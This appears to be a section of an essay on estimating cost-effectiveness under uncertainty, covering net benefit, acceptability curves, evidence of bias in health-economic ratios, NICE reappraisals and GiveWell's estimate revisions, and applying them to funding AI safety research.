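This form of net benefit is an amount of money. Stinnett and Mullahy's original version, net health benefit, divides everything by λ to give Δe − Δc/λ, the health gained minus the health that the same money would have bought elsewhere. Both versions always give the same answer on whether a treatment is worth adopting. The monetary version can combine several kinds of effect, each with its own price.

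Ranking by net benefit puts Willan's three treatments in the right order. At $10,000 per year of life, their net benefits are $22,000, $44,000 and $42,000, and the order is the same at any other positive price.

The statistics are simple because nothing uncertain appears in a denominator. Using the earlier notation, with x and y for the estimated effect and cost, s_x and s_y for their standard errors, and s_xy for the covariance of their errors, the estimate has

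mean = λx − y

variance = λ²s_x² + s_y² − 2λs_xy

If x and y are approximately normal, so is the net benefit, and its ordinary 95% interval is finite no matter how close the effect is to zero. The results below are for the program with a cost of $1 million (standard error $0.1 million) and an effect of 2 units (standard error 1.5 units).

| Price per unit | Net benefit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
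| $100,000 | −$0.8 million | −$1.15 million to −$0.45 million |
| $500,000 | $0 | −$1.5 million to $1.5 million |
| $1 million | $1 million | −$1.9 million to $3.9 million |
| $2 million | $3 million | −$2.9 million to $8.9 million |

At $100,000 per unit the interval is entirely below zero, and at the other prices it includes zero. This matches the Fieller set. *Fieller's method and net health benefits* (Heitjan, 2000) showed that the Fieller set always consists of exactly the prices at which net benefit is not significantly different from zero.

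Replacing the candidate ratio ρ in Fieller's test with the price λ gives the net benefit divided by its standard error, with the sign reversed. Rejecting λ as a possible ratio is therefore equivalent to finding a significant net benefit at that price.

Net benefit extracts no more information from the data than Fieller's method, but its results are easier to read. In the prostate cancer trial, the 95% Fieller interval runs from −$1,764 to $378 per quality-adjusted week, a range that mixes incompatible meanings. The range is easier to interpret as a list of prices someone might pay for such a week. Anyone who would pay more than $378, or about 20,000 Canadian dollars per QALY, can be confident that adding mitoxantrone is worthwhile.

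### Acceptability curves

An analyst may not know a payer's price, and different payers have different prices. In 1994, Ben van Hout and colleagues proposed a way to present the results for all of these prices, the cost-effectiveness acceptability curve. Its horizontal axis shows the price per unit, and its vertical axis, in the reading that later became standard, shows the probability that net benefit is positive.

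Heitjan's chapter in Briggs's book plots the curve for a small trial of a drug for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After one month, 84% of patients on the drug were alive, compared with 56% on placebo. The drug added 1,380 guilders to the average cost of about 34,000. At a price of zero per survivor, only savings count, and the drug has about a 40% chance of being worth using. The probability passes 95% at about 40,000 guilders per survivor. At very high prices only survival matters, so the curve levels off near 99%, the probability that the drug saves lives.

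The Fieller sets for the same trial are much harder to interpret. The 95% set runs from −108,400 to 55,900 guilders per survivor, while the 98% set contains every value except those between 135,200 and 324,600. By Heitjan's theorem, the excluded values are the prices per survivor at which the drug's net benefit is significantly positive at the 2% level. At lower prices the extra cost could still outweigh the benefit, and at higher prices the result depends almost entirely on the difference in survival, which isn't significant at that level.

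Heitjan warns that the height of the curve is a probability only in the Bayesian sense, so it depends on what the analyst believed before the trial. In classical statistics, a drug's true net benefit is a fixed number, either positive or not, so a trial alone cannot give the probability that it is positive. The sepsis curve assumes a flat prior, in which every difference in cost and survival is equally plausible before the trial. Heitjan doubts that anyone believes this but considers it a fair approximation for a trial of that size. A flat prior is much harder to defend when the data are weak, for the same reasons that the optimizer's curse is worse for noisy estimates.

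A reader can also mistake a low probability for a bad option, because the curve shows the probability that net benefit is positive but not how large it is. Suppose a funder values a basis point of risk averted at $20 million and considers the earlier $10 million grant, which has a 10% chance of averting 10 basis points and otherwise averts 0.01 basis points. Success gives a net benefit of $190 million and failure gives about −$10 million. The expected net benefit is about $10 million, even though the curve would be at only 10%.

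### The price per unit

Van Hout helped invent the acceptability curve but thought it premature to abandon ratios, because net benefit assumes that the payer knows the price. Another chapter of Briggs's book reports that the Netherlands had accepted lung transplants at roughly eleven times the cost per life-year of cervical cancer screening, and had turned down other programs with high ratios. No single price fits these decisions. Van Hout also found ratios easier to explain. A doctor can make sense of a cost per additional patient who survives without a further heart attack, but is unlikely to know what to do with a negative net benefit.

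Heitjan replies that a payer with a fixed budget has a price even if no one has calculated it. An insurer could rank all the treatments it might cover by ICER, after removing any that a mixture of others would beat, and buy from the lowest ICER upward until the money runs out. The ICER of the last treatment it can afford is the insurer's price, which economists call the shadow price. An insurer selling generous plans will have a higher shadow price than one selling basic plans. Heitjan therefore regards the lack of a universal price as part of the method, and recommends showing results over a range of prices.

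The objection is a good reason to publish the estimated cost and effect separately, along with the net benefit at several prices. It is a weaker reason to prefer ratios, since anyone who acts on a ratio also has to compare it with a price. The economist Brendon Andrews finds that giving regulators a ratio (an ICER) instead of a net benefit may cause errors when the size of the benefits and costs is ambiguous. In *Handling uncertainty when performing economic evaluation of healthcare interventions*, Briggs and Gray (1999) recommended Fieller's method or the bootstrap to analysts who want an interval for a ratio, but thought acceptability curves might be more useful to decision-makers.

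An AI safety funder would need a price per basis point, which no market provides, though a funding bar implies one.

### Projects without trial data

Simulated trials show how well a method handles sampling error, the variation that comes from which patients happen to enroll. They assume that the estimates of cost and effect are right on average and that the data show how much those estimates vary, but neither assumption is safe for a project whose effect is a guess.

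The result can be very sensitive to the first assumption. Suppose an unnoticed bias makes an estimated net benefit one standard error too high. A 95% interval that performs perfectly in simulations then contains the true value only 83% of the time. Quadrupling the sample halves the standard error but leaves the bias unchanged, so the bias becomes two standard errors and coverage falls to 48%. The main errors in an AI safety estimate, such as a mistaken account of how a research program would reduce risk, are likely to be biases of this kind.

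Showing that something is cost-effective can also require a large sample, which a grant for AI safety research doesn't provide. Van Hout simulated a heart treatment that raised the share of patients who avoided further trouble from 80% to 90%. A trial needed about 290 patients to have a 90% chance of showing that the treatment worked, but 700 or 800 to have the same chance of showing that it was cost-effective.

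Net benefit still makes the arithmetic easier for such a funder. The expected net benefit requires only the expected effect and the expected cost, and it stays finite even if the project might achieve nothing or do harm. It is positive exactly when the expected effect, multiplied by the price, exceeds the expected cost, so it leads to the same decision as the ratio of means without becoming unstable when the effect is near zero. But the spread around it is only as reliable as the funder's guesses. Van Hout and colleagues had this problem when they tried to plan a trial using their own prior beliefs. The answer was so sensitive to the prior that a slight change could have produced almost any result they wanted, even though their field had decades of earlier trials to consult.

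## What the record of published health-economic ratios shows

Simulated trials assume that estimates are right on average. Health economists have published tens of thousands of cost-effectiveness ratios since the 1970s, which provide some evidence on whether this is true of real estimates.

A published ICER can look too good for several reasons. The trial behind it may have produced a favorable result by chance, and that result may be why anyone published the ratio or acted on it, which is the optimizer's curse. Someone with an interest in the answer may have chosen the model's assumptions. A ratio that was right at first can also go out of date as prices or medical practice change. Few studies can separate these explanations, and chance is the hardest to isolate.

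### Clustering below the threshold

In *Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* (2006), Bell, Urbach and colleagues collected 1,433 ratios from 494 studies published between 1976 and 2001. At the time, analysts often treated about $50,000 per QALY as the limit of good value. Half of the ratios were below $20,000, 68% below $50,000 and 79% below $100,000.

Bell and colleagues found surprisingly few ratios between $50,000 and $100,000. They suggested that companies may not bring poor-value treatments to market, that analysts and journals may find middling results dull, or that some analysts adjust their models or suppress bad results.

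The small share of ratios between $50,000 and $100,000 is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The actual share was 10.8%, and a smooth lognormal curve with the same median ($20,133) and upper quartile ($74,400) would put about 11.5% there. If analysts were adjusting their models to get under $50,000, there should be too many ratios just below that figure and too few just above it, but the published bands are too wide to show whether that happened.

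The choice of ratio to quote also matters, because many studies report several, for different patients or comparisons. The median was $8,784 for the lowest ratio in each study and $31,104 for the highest.

### Who paid for the study

The evidence on sponsorship is stronger. In Bell and colleagues' review, the median ratio was $13,083 in industry-funded studies and $27,400 in studies with other known funders. After adjustment for other features of the studies, the odds of a favourable result were higher in the industry-funded group. They were 2.1 times as high for a ratio below $20,000 (95% interval 1.3 to 3.3), 3.2 times as high for one below $50,000 (1.8 to 5.7), and 3.3 times as high for one below $100,000 (1.6 to 6.8).

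Xie and Zhou repeated the exercise in the BMJ in 2022 with 8,192 studies, 2,437 of them sponsored by industry. According to *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, a critical commentary on their paper, more than 78% of the industry-sponsored studies had a ratio below $50,000, compared with 65.4% of the others. The unadjusted odds ratio is about 1.9. Both reviews drew on the same registry at Tufts University, so the second does not independently confirm the first. *Perspective and Costing in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, 1974–2018* covers 19,946 cost-per-QALY ratios. Among those that count only healthcare costs and benefits, the median was $18,000 with drug or device industry sponsorship and $31,000 without it.

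These gaps don't prove that companies distort their models, because a company may pay for studies only of products it expects to do well, or publish only the favourable ones. Comparing studies of a single disease removes some of the differences between products. *Reviewing the quality, health benefit and value for money of chemotherapy*, which covers treatments for metastatic breast cancer, found a positive net benefit in 14 of 25 industry-sponsored results and 1 of 23 others. The review found no apparent link between sponsorship and study quality, so a reader could not have spotted the difference by checking the methods.

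*When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* found that every company-sponsored study reached a favourable conclusion about the sponsor's statin, including in comparisons with competing statins. Two companies can't both be right if each finds its own drug better value than the other's for the same patients at the same prices.

The clearest evidence that financial interest affects modelling comes from cases where two teams analyzed the same treatment. Bell and colleagues cite research on submissions to NICE which found that manufacturers reported significantly lower, and so more favorable, cost-effectiveness ratios than academic assessors did for identical technologies. The companies' choice of what to study can't explain that difference. Luck probably can't explain much of it either, since a lucky trial result would improve both teams' estimates if both used it. The comparison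 doesn't show which team's estimates were more accurate.

The same problem can affect AI safety estimates when the people making them work in the field or want the grant. The inputs to these estimates are guesses, which leave more room for the problem than a drug model does.

### When NICE looks again

England's Cancer Drugs Fund provides a rare chance to compare early and late estimates. Since 2016, NICE has been able to recommend a promising but uncertain cancer drug for temporary use through the fund while researchers collect more data. NICE then appraises the drug again.

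*Don't Think Twice, It's All Right* (Kang and Cairns, 2022) reviewed the first 24 drugs to leave the fund. NICE kept the same recommendation for 18, changed it slightly for three, and did not recommend the other three for routine use. *Bridging the Uncertainty* (Afsardeir) counted 23 positive decisions among 24 reappraisals between February 2022 and March 2025, a period that partly overlaps with the earlier review.

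Few drugs moved across the threshold, but that is weak evidence about the accuracy of the original ICERs. A company can offer a lower price at the second appraisal, so a drug can pass even if it works less well than NICE first thought. Other costs change too. *The impact of inflation on incremental costs in HTA* (Large, 2026) applies assumed inflation rates to 11 published evaluations, which is one way to separate the effect of rising costs from the effect of any change in the evidence.

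The health gain is a better test because it doesn't depend on price. Simmons, Lilley and Lee (2022), in *Comparing Outcomes Pre- and Post-Cancer Drugs Fund*, compared the estimated gain in life years for 13 drugs when they entered and left the fund. The estimate rose for seven drugs and fell for six, and the average rose from 1.30 to 1.46 years. One drug, whose estimate rose by 1.19 years, accounts for about 60% of that increase.

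The drug industry's trade association funded that study, but Afsardeir also found that the gains companies claimed were broadly similar at entry and exit. A more important weakness is that the comparison leaves out two drugs that were never reappraised. One had lost its licence and the other's manufacturer abandoned the appraisal, so these may well have been the biggest disappointments.

Early results from NICE staff are less reassuring. Okediji, Austin and colleagues, in *Does participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund resolve uncertainty*, examined 12 randomly chosen appraisals and found that 47% of the 30 uncertainties NICE had named were still unresolved at the end. In four of the appraisals, the drug's effect had weakened, and the hazard ratio rose by 0.05 on average. A hazard ratio compares the rate of death or disease progression on the drug with the rate on the alternative, so a rise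 from 0.70 to 0.75 would mean that the drug cuts the rate by 25% instead of 30%.

These comparisons are all weak tests for luck, because the later data mostly come from the same trial with longer follow-up. Gibbons and Latimer (2024), in *Prevalence of immature survival data for anti-cancer drugs*, report that an average of 37% of trial patients had died when a drug entered the fund and 56% when it left. About two-thirds of the deaths in the later analysis were therefore already in the earlier one, so much of any early luck would remain in the later result. Data from new patients would provide a much stronger test.

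### Rerunning the models

Another approach is to rerun the original model with newer data. Gibbons and Latimer describe a 2021 study in which Tai and colleagues rebuilt the model from one NICE appraisal and added survival data from longer follow-up. The ICER halved because the early data had understated the drug's benefit. The optimizer's curse predicts the opposite, but this is a single case, and Gibbons and Latimer knew of no other such study of a NICE appraisal.

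NICE rarely checks estimates for drugs outside the Cancer Drugs Fund. Gibbons and Latimer reviewed 102 cancer appraisals from 2018 to 2022. Of these, 57 relied on immature survival data, and 22 of those 57 put the drug in the fund. They found that NICE had reappraised only one of the other 35 with updated survival data. *An Assessment of the Maturity of Cancer Survival Data* (Kang, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) classed the data as highly immature in 39% of 301 appraisals, which usually meant that fewer than a fifth of the trial's patients had died.

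Metry, Latimer and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world evidence (RWE) at NICE*, reran the models for 11 cancer drug cases using records of patients whom the National Health Service had treated. Survival was worse than in the trials in nine cases. The ICER rose by at least 20% in five cases and moved by 5% or less in four. These are some of the changes:

| Drug and cancer | Extra cost | QALY gain | ICER |
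|---|---|---|---|
| Obinutuzumab, lymphoma | −36% | −79% | +199% |
| Nivolumab, lung | −6% | −53% | +105% |
| Olaparib, ovarian | +15% | −37% | +82% |
| Abemaciclib, breast | −39% | −41% | +5% |
| Tisagenlecleucel, leukaemia | 0% | +28% | −22% |

The ICER for abemaciclib barely changed, even though patients gained 41% fewer QALYs, because the extra cost fell by nearly the same percentage. A ratio can therefore stay stable even when the cost and QALY estimates behind it both contain large errors.

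Metry and colleagues report that the ICER fell in two cases, tisagenlecleucel and the lung cancer drug osimertinib. The 9% fall they give for osimertinib looks doubtful, because their own figures for its extra cost (down 38%) and QALY gain (down 46%) imply a rise of about 15%.

Metry and colleagues think the new ICERs could have changed NICE's decision in the five cases with the largest increases, though this is far from certain. Hospital records often covered only about two years, while several of the trials had run for five or more, so the reruns had to project survival further ahead. They also chose cases partly because the hospital and trial data seemed to differ, so five out of 11 is not an estimate of how often NICE gets a decision wrong. NICE's report on the work, *Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access* (Claire, Adam and colleagues, 2025), recommends making such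 reruns a standard part of reappraisals where the data allow.

The reruns can't show whether chance inflated the original trials' results. The hospital data covered only patients who took the new drug, so Metry and colleagues assumed that its effect relative to the alternative was the same as in the trial. They mainly measured the difference between trial patients and ordinary patients. Ordinary patients are often older and sicker, so an estimate that is right for trial patients can be wrong for them.

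The largest of these errors was only a factor of three, but drug estimates start from trial data. NunoSempere's guess at how much the AI safety community has reduced existential risk spans a factor of 200.

### Exaggerated trial effects

Luck matters most when trials are small and people act only on statistically significant results. A trial's power is its chance of getting a significant result if the treatment works as well as assumed. When power is low, an estimate must be well above the true effect to reach significance, so significant estimates are too high on average. Statisticians measure this with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect.

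*Dyslexia treatment studies*, a review of trials of reading treatments, calculates that a trial with 20 people per group would have 28% power and an exaggeration ratio of 1.83, given a plausible true effect. A less efficient analysis would lower the power to 13% and raise the ratio to 3.01. The table adds two higher-power cases, calculated for estimates that follow a bell curve. The last column shows the approximate true ICER when the reported one is £20,000 per QALY, assuming the cost is right and the QALY gain is proportional to the trial's effect.

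| Power | Exaggeration ratio | True ICER |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.12 | £22,500 |
| 50% | 1.41 | £28,000 |
| 28% | 1.83 | £37,000 |
| 13% | 3.01 | £60,000 |

With NICE's threshold of £25,000 to £35,000, the treatment would be good value in the first row and poor value in the last two.

*Declaring and Diagnosing Research Designs* applies the same idea to a health trial that assigned treatment to 50 clusters of people. In simulations, the significant results overstated the effect on deaths twofold and the effect on children's weight fourfold. Like the figures in the table, these depend on an assumed true effect. They show how much selection for significance would exaggerate the results of weak trials, but not how weak the trials behind published ICERs are. Most of the cancer appraisals that Gibbons and Latimer reviewed relied on large, late-stage (phase 3) trials, where the exaggeration should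 be smaller. That would fit the modest average changes among drugs leaving the Cancer Drugs Fund.

### How much of this is the optimizer's curse

There is little direct evidence of the optimizer's curse in health economics. The sponsorship studies can't distinguish results that look good by chance from modelling that favors the sponsor, and the Cancer Drugs Fund selects drugs because their value is uncertain, not because they have the best ICERs available.

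A direct test would rank many treatments by their early ICERs, then estimate the value of all of them again using new patients, the same prices and analysts with no stake in the result. If the curse affected the early estimates, the estimated value of the top-ranked treatments would tend to fall the most, especially where the first estimate was noisier. The test would have to include the treatments that ranked poorly, because some of them will have looked worse than they were by chance, and their estimates should improve. NICE's record is least useful here, since a company whose drug was rejected may never return with better data, and one whose drug was accepted has little reason to collect data that might show the acceptance was a mistake.

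The curse can also arise inside a single model, where it would be easier to check. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman describes an analyst who picks the option with the higher estimated payoff for each group in a decision model and uses those same estimates to value the whole plan. The total will be too high, even if every choice was the best one given the data. Using one part of the data to make the choices and another to estimate the payoffs (cross-fitting) would show by how much.

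## What happened when charity estimates were redone

Charity evaluators sometimes redo their own estimates and publish the reasons for each change. Most of the examples below come from GiveWell, which compares programs with giving cash to very poor households. GiveWell estimates that a program rated "10x" does ten times as much good per dollar as the cash. These programs are much easier to measure than AI safety research, because someone can count vaccinated children or hanging bed nets, but some of the estimates still changed a great deal.

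### A hundredfold error in a spreadsheet

The largest correction dates from 2011. A major reference work, *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, had estimated that treating children for intestinal worms cost $3.41 per DALY averted, which made deworming the second-best value of any health program it covered. GiveWell spent months obtaining the spreadsheet behind that figure and found five errors. Correcting them raised the estimate to $326.43 per DALY, 96 times as much, according to GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*.

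Nearly all the benefit in the spreadsheet came from curing one symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm, and three of the errors multiplied together in the estimate for that symptom. The source table listed children at risk of the symptom, only about 5% of whom would develop it, but the spreadsheet counted all of them as impaired. The spreadsheet also applied the table's rates, which were per 100,000 children of a given age, to a population of all ages, and this inflated the number of cases by another factor of about five. Two entries were also swapped in the official list of disability weights, so the symptom had a weight of 0.463, nearly that of blindness, instead of 0.024. Together these errors overstated the harm from this symptom about 1,850 times. The total changed by less because the errors affected other symptoms less.

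A rough check could have exposed the mistake. The spreadsheet's figures implied that the symptom caused about 11.2 million DALYs a year among Latin American children aged 5 to 14. The official estimate for all roundworm symptoms in that group was 31,000. Running simulations with a range around each input would not have helped, because the results would have clustered around the wrong answer.

Including long-term effects reduced the corrected figure to $138 per DALY, and a volunteer working separately arrived at $83. GiveWell settled on a best estimate of $30 to $80 for deworming overall, which includes treatment for a second kind of worm. Its first attempt at a correction had missed one of the five errors and added new mistakes. GiveWell (2013) later published an account by an outside reader who worked through its spreadsheets and found a couple more errors, none as serious.

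GiveWell chose this estimate partly because it looked too good, and another study had already estimated the cost at $280 per DALY. So the case can't show how common such errors are, and GiveWell had not examined the volume's other estimates in the same depth. But the volume also contained a misplaced decimal point. In one place, its figure for the second kind of worm was printed as $3.36 to $6.92 per DALY instead of $336 to $692.

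### Later changes to deworming, cash and therapy

GiveWell's case for deworming came to depend on a different benefit, higher adult income. Follow-ups of a trial in Kenya found that children treated for worms later earned about 10% more. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect because no other study has replicated it and because the treatment had much smaller effects on things that might raise income, such as years of schooling.

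The discount works like the shrinkage described earlier. If GiveWell had expected no effect before seeing the trial, a weight of 0.13 would mean it thinks the trial's error is typically about 2.6 times as large as the real differences between such programs. Doubling the weight to 0.26 would double the estimated income benefit. GiveWell admits it may be correcting too much or too little, since nobody observes the true effect.

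How long the benefit lasts is also uncertain. The Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* pointed out that GiveWell assumed the income gains would last 40 years without declining, although the trial's data suggested that they faded. GiveWell expected the criticism to lower its estimate by 10% to 30%, and thought that this reduction would have affected $2 million to $8 million in funding.

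Other revisions raised deworming estimates. New data on how many people have worms raised GiveWell's estimate for one charity, the END Fund, from 4.8x to 10.5x, mainly because its program in Angola looked much more cost-effective. The same update raised the estimates for some programs and lowered them for others, which also changed their ranking.

Even GiveWell's estimate for cash transfers has changed. The Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* argued that GiveWell should lower it by 38%, because recipients were richer than the model assumed. But in 2024 GiveWell raised it to three or four times its old value. GiveDirectly, the charity that makes the transfers, said one reason was evidence that families were still spending more several years later. *A dozen doubts* also proposed several changes to GiveWell's bed-net model that would together have cut the estimated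 effect by 29%.

This revision could have changed every other rating, because GiveWell measures them as multiples of cash. A program rated 10x would have fallen to about 3x without doing any less good. GiveWell kept the old benchmark, so ratings from before and after 2024 are still comparable. But a 10x rating no longer means GiveWell thinks the program does ten times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly.

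Two evaluators can also disagree widely about one charity. StrongMinds treats depression with group therapy in Africa. The Happier Lives Institute estimated that it was about 12 times as cost-effective as cash transfers in 2021, 9 times in 2022 and just under 4 times in late 2023. GiveWell's early 2023 estimate was lower, at about 2.3 times, largely because GiveWell discounted the trial results more heavily and expected smaller benefits for patients' families.

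### Looking back at grants

In 2025 GiveWell began publishing "lookbacks", which compare what it expected from a grant with what it believes happened. The first two covered programs in Nigeria. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) reports that the estimate rose for one program and fell for the other.

New Incentives pays caregivers small sums to have their children vaccinated. GiveWell rated its first $17 million grant at 11x and later raised this to 25x. It now thinks the grant averted about 7,900 deaths instead of 4,300. The estimates rose mainly because the cost per enrolled child fell from about $40 to $20 as the program grew and the Nigerian currency lost value.

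In its lookback, GiveWell first estimated that all its funding for New Incentives, about $120 million, had averted or would avert 27,000 deaths. Less than two weeks later, it found an error and raised the total to about 45,000. An outside reader who tried to check the first total got a much lower upper limit, but had counted one year's enrolment instead of seven. Vicky, a research associate at GiveWell, replied that the funding would cover about 6.3 million children, of whom about 1.2 million would not otherwise have been vaccinated. Vicky put an unvaccinated child's chance of dying from a vaccine-preventable disease at 3% to 8%, and said vaccination roughly halves it. Those figures imply between 18,000 and 48,000 deaths averted. Both totals fall inside that range, so this rough check could not have revealed the error.

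Helen Keller Intl provides vitamin A supplements to young children. GiveWell rated its $7.5 million grant for the program in Nigeria at 24x in 2021, and later at 2x to 11x depending on the state. The estimated number of deaths averted in the first two years fell from about 2,200 to 450, although the program delivered about as many supplements as planned.

According to GiveWell, changes to two inputs caused most of the fall. A new national survey lowered the estimated share of children with vitamin A deficiency from 25% to 14%. GiveWell also raised its estimate of the share of children who would have received supplements without the program from 5% to 45%. The 5% was a rough guess that GiveWell had used for every country where it funded the charity. Each change alone cuts the value-per-dollar estimate by about 45%, and together they cut it by about 70%. A smaller change partly offset this.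 The new figure is also uncertain, because the survey measured deficiency in two ways that gave very different results.

GiveWell has since revised its vitamin A estimate again. The original trials found that supplements reduced child deaths by 19% on average, but GiveWell now expects a reduction of only 1% to 11% in the places it models. It still rates its most recent vitamin A grant at 25x because it can choose the locations where the program looks best. Choosing this way is a sensible use of local data, but selecting from a larger number of noisy estimates also increases exposure to the optimizer's curse. GiveWell had already named this risk in its lookback, when discussing the choice between states.

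### Chlorine dispensers and a second correction

Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program puts chlorine dispensers beside village water sources. In 2022, GiveWell granted the program about $65 million for Kenya, Uganda and Malawi, and rated the grant at 7x. In September 2025, GiveWell's *Lookback* lowered the rating to 5x, after a survey suggested that about 40% fewer people in Kenya were using the dispensers than the charity's monitoring had shown. For Uganda and Malawi, where it had no such survey, GiveWell assumed a shortfall of 25%.

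That correction was much too small. An independent survey in Uganda and Malawi led GiveWell to conclude that about 2 million people were using the dispensers, not 5 million, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*. If the benefit is proportional to the number of users, the grant's rating should have been between 2x and 3x. GiveWell decided not to renew the funding. Evidence Action redid its estimates with the new data and got $618 per DALY in the part of Uganda where it is staying and $1,061 in Malawi, which was too expensive by its own standard.

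In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), program director Julie Faller attributes the gap to three or four biases that multiplied together. For example, staff tested water by matching its colour to a wheel, which takes some judgment, and they did not always choose households as the written procedure required. Four biases that each inflated the count by a third would make it about three times too high.

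Outside critics had examined this program in 2022. One prize-winning critique proposed changes to how GiveWell combined trials, counted medical costs and treated future benefits. GiveWell expected these changes to alter the estimate by 5% to 10%. The largest error was in the number of people using the dispensers, and nobody could have found it by reading the model.

### Two grants that did about as well as expected

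GiveWell reviewed a 2023 grant for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo and concluded that it was about as cost-effective as expected. This was the strongest of the tests because it measured deaths as well as the model's inputs. Net campaigns reached different provinces at different times, so researchers could compare children born before and after them. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 29* reports that the campaigns cut the risk of death by about a quarter, close to what the model assumed. Other health services that arrived with the nets could explain some of the reduction. GiveWell has since made its largest grant ever, $276 million, for more nets in the same country (*The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*).

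The other grants helped Tanzania's government stock a drug for childhood pneumonia. The share of clinics that had the drug rose from 48% to 90%, and GiveWell again judged the result to be about what it had expected. But the government already wanted to stock more of the drug, so nobody knows how much of the increase the grants caused. Stocks of other medicines rose more slowly, which GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* treats as indirect evidence that the grants helped.

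### How far the estimates moved

The table expresses every revision as a change in value per dollar, so a factor below 1 means the new estimate was lower than the earlier one.

| Estimate | Before | After | New ÷ old | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deworming, reference work | $3.41 per DALY | $326.43 per DALY | 0.01 | Spreadsheet errors |
| END Fund, deworming | 4.8x | 10.5x | 2.2 | New data on worm infections |
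| Cash transfers | 1x | 3x to 4x | 3 to 4 | Longer-lasting gains and other new evidence |
| New Incentives | 11x | 25x | 2.3 | Cost per child halved |
| Helen Keller, Nigeria | 24x | 2x to 11x | 0.1 to 0.5 | Less deficiency, more coverage without the program |
| Water dispensers, first revision | 7x | 5x | 0.7 | Fewer users |
| Water dispensers, after the survey | 7x | 2x to 3x (implied) | 0.3 to 0.4 | Far fewer users |
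| Nets, DR Congo | – | About as expected | About 1 | – |
| Pneumonia drug, Tanzania | – | About as expected | About 1 | – |

These cases are not a random sample. GiveWell picked its first two lookbacks because enough time had passed, the findings could inform upcoming decisions, and the grants were large or otherwise important. It reviews only some of its completed grants, and it chose four of its lookbacks to present at the 2026 webinar. The deworming figure attracted attention because it looked implausible, and outside critics usually look for mistakes.

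GiveWell looked back on five grants, and the typical revision to its estimates was about a factor of two. Three estimates moved by at least that much, two down and one up. Five hand-picked cases are too few to test for the optimizer's curse. The revisions also understate the full error, because most lookbacks update costs, coverage and disease rates without measuring whether fewer people died.

An early version of GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) counts 8 of GiveWell's 21 predictions about New Incentives as accurate. GiveWell had been too pessimistic about whether the program would keep its quality as it grew, and too optimistic about vaccine shortages.

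### The range around a bed-net estimate

The evidence for bed nets is some of the best in global health and includes many randomized trials. In December 2023 GiveWell published a simplified model of a net campaign in Uganda with a range for each important input. Each range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of GiveWell researchers' beliefs, so it leaves out half of the probability.

| Input | Best guess | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
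|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child reached | $22 | $18 | $30 |
| Years of effective protection | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Death rate from malaria, under age five | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Reduction in malaria deaths | 51% | 45% | 58% |
| Adjustment for money other funders would have given | −33% | −58% | −14% |
| Value per dollar | 18x | 7x | 27x |

The reduction in malaria deaths, the quantity measured in trials, has the narrowest range, with a high end only 1.3 times the low end. The malaria death rate has a threefold range. The adjustment for other funders, which no trial can measure, has a twofold range, leaving between 42% and 86% of the benefit.

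If the uncertainty in the final figure is roughly lognormal, a middle-half range of 7x to 27x implies a 90% range of about 3x to 70x, with the top about 27 times the bottom.

### Noise in the inputs

GiveWell has described two cases in which it put noisy data into its models without enough scepticism. The first concerns mosquitoes' resistance to the insecticide on bed nets. Researchers test this by exposing mosquitoes to the insecticide and counting how many die. In many countries, individual test results range from 0% to 100%. GiveWell averaged the tests within each country and, as a result, reduced the estimated effect of nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria.

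All else equal, those adjustments make a net look about twice as effective in Nigeria as in Chad. Mosquito populations don't change that sharply at a border, and a published model using information from neighbouring areas gave much smoother results. GiveWell concluded that it might be sending too little money to Chad. It proposed using such a model or moving each country's figure toward the regional average.

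The second case concerns rotavirus, one cause of fatal diarrhoea in children. To estimate how many of these deaths a vaccine could prevent, GiveWell divided rotavirus deaths by all diarrhoea deaths in each region. This gave about 2% (195 ÷ 11,546) in the Indian state of Bihar and 36% (3,857 ÷ 10,839) in Bauchi, Nigeria. The model therefore implied that the vaccine would prevent almost no diarrhoea deaths in Bihar, although a trial in India had found that it reduced severe stomach infections by 54%.

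Fixing the rotavirus figure would have changed the overall estimates only slightly, because the programs promote several vaccines. But as in this case, data get noisier when analysts divide them by disease, age and region. Both errors made good options look bad. A funder who checks only the programs with the highest estimates will find overestimates but miss underestimates like these.

### Haber's proposal and GiveWell's reply

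Noah Haber's essay *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem* shared first prize in GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism of its models. According to GiveWell's summary, Haber argued that the optimizer's curse lowers the value of the whole portfolio, even for a funder who doesn't mind risk. Haber recommended simulating each model with distributions for its important inputs and ranking programs by a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th.

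GiveWell replied in December 2023 that ranking by a low percentile would correct for weak evidence twice. It had already reduced the deworming effect by 87% because the evidence was weak, while it took the results for seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value because those trials were good. GiveWell preferred to adjust each input separately, because its staff have a better sense of how much deworming could plausibly raise income than of how cost-effective a deworming program could be.

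We can test this reply on projects A and B from the earlier discussion of the optimizer's curse. A had a fairly precise estimate of 3 times the prior median, and B had a very noisy estimate of 30 times that median.

| Measure, in multiples of the prior median | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile of the unadjusted estimate | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Median after shrinkage | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Mean after shrinkage | 2.8 | 3.4 |
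| 20th percentile after shrinkage | 1.8 | 0.8 |

GiveWell is right about double correction. Ranking by the 20th percentile after shrinkage puts B far behind A, although B's expected value is higher. Applying the same rule to the unadjusted estimates corrects B too little. To match the medians after shrinkage, a funder would have to use the 37th percentile of A's unadjusted estimate and the 12th percentile of B's, so no fixed percentile can replace a prior.

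A low percentile would also be a poor guide to the value of AI safety work, because any project with more than a 20% chance of failing would be judged only by what it achieves when it fails. The $10 million research grant described earlier, with its one-in-ten chance of averting 10 basis points, would count as averting 0.01 basis points.

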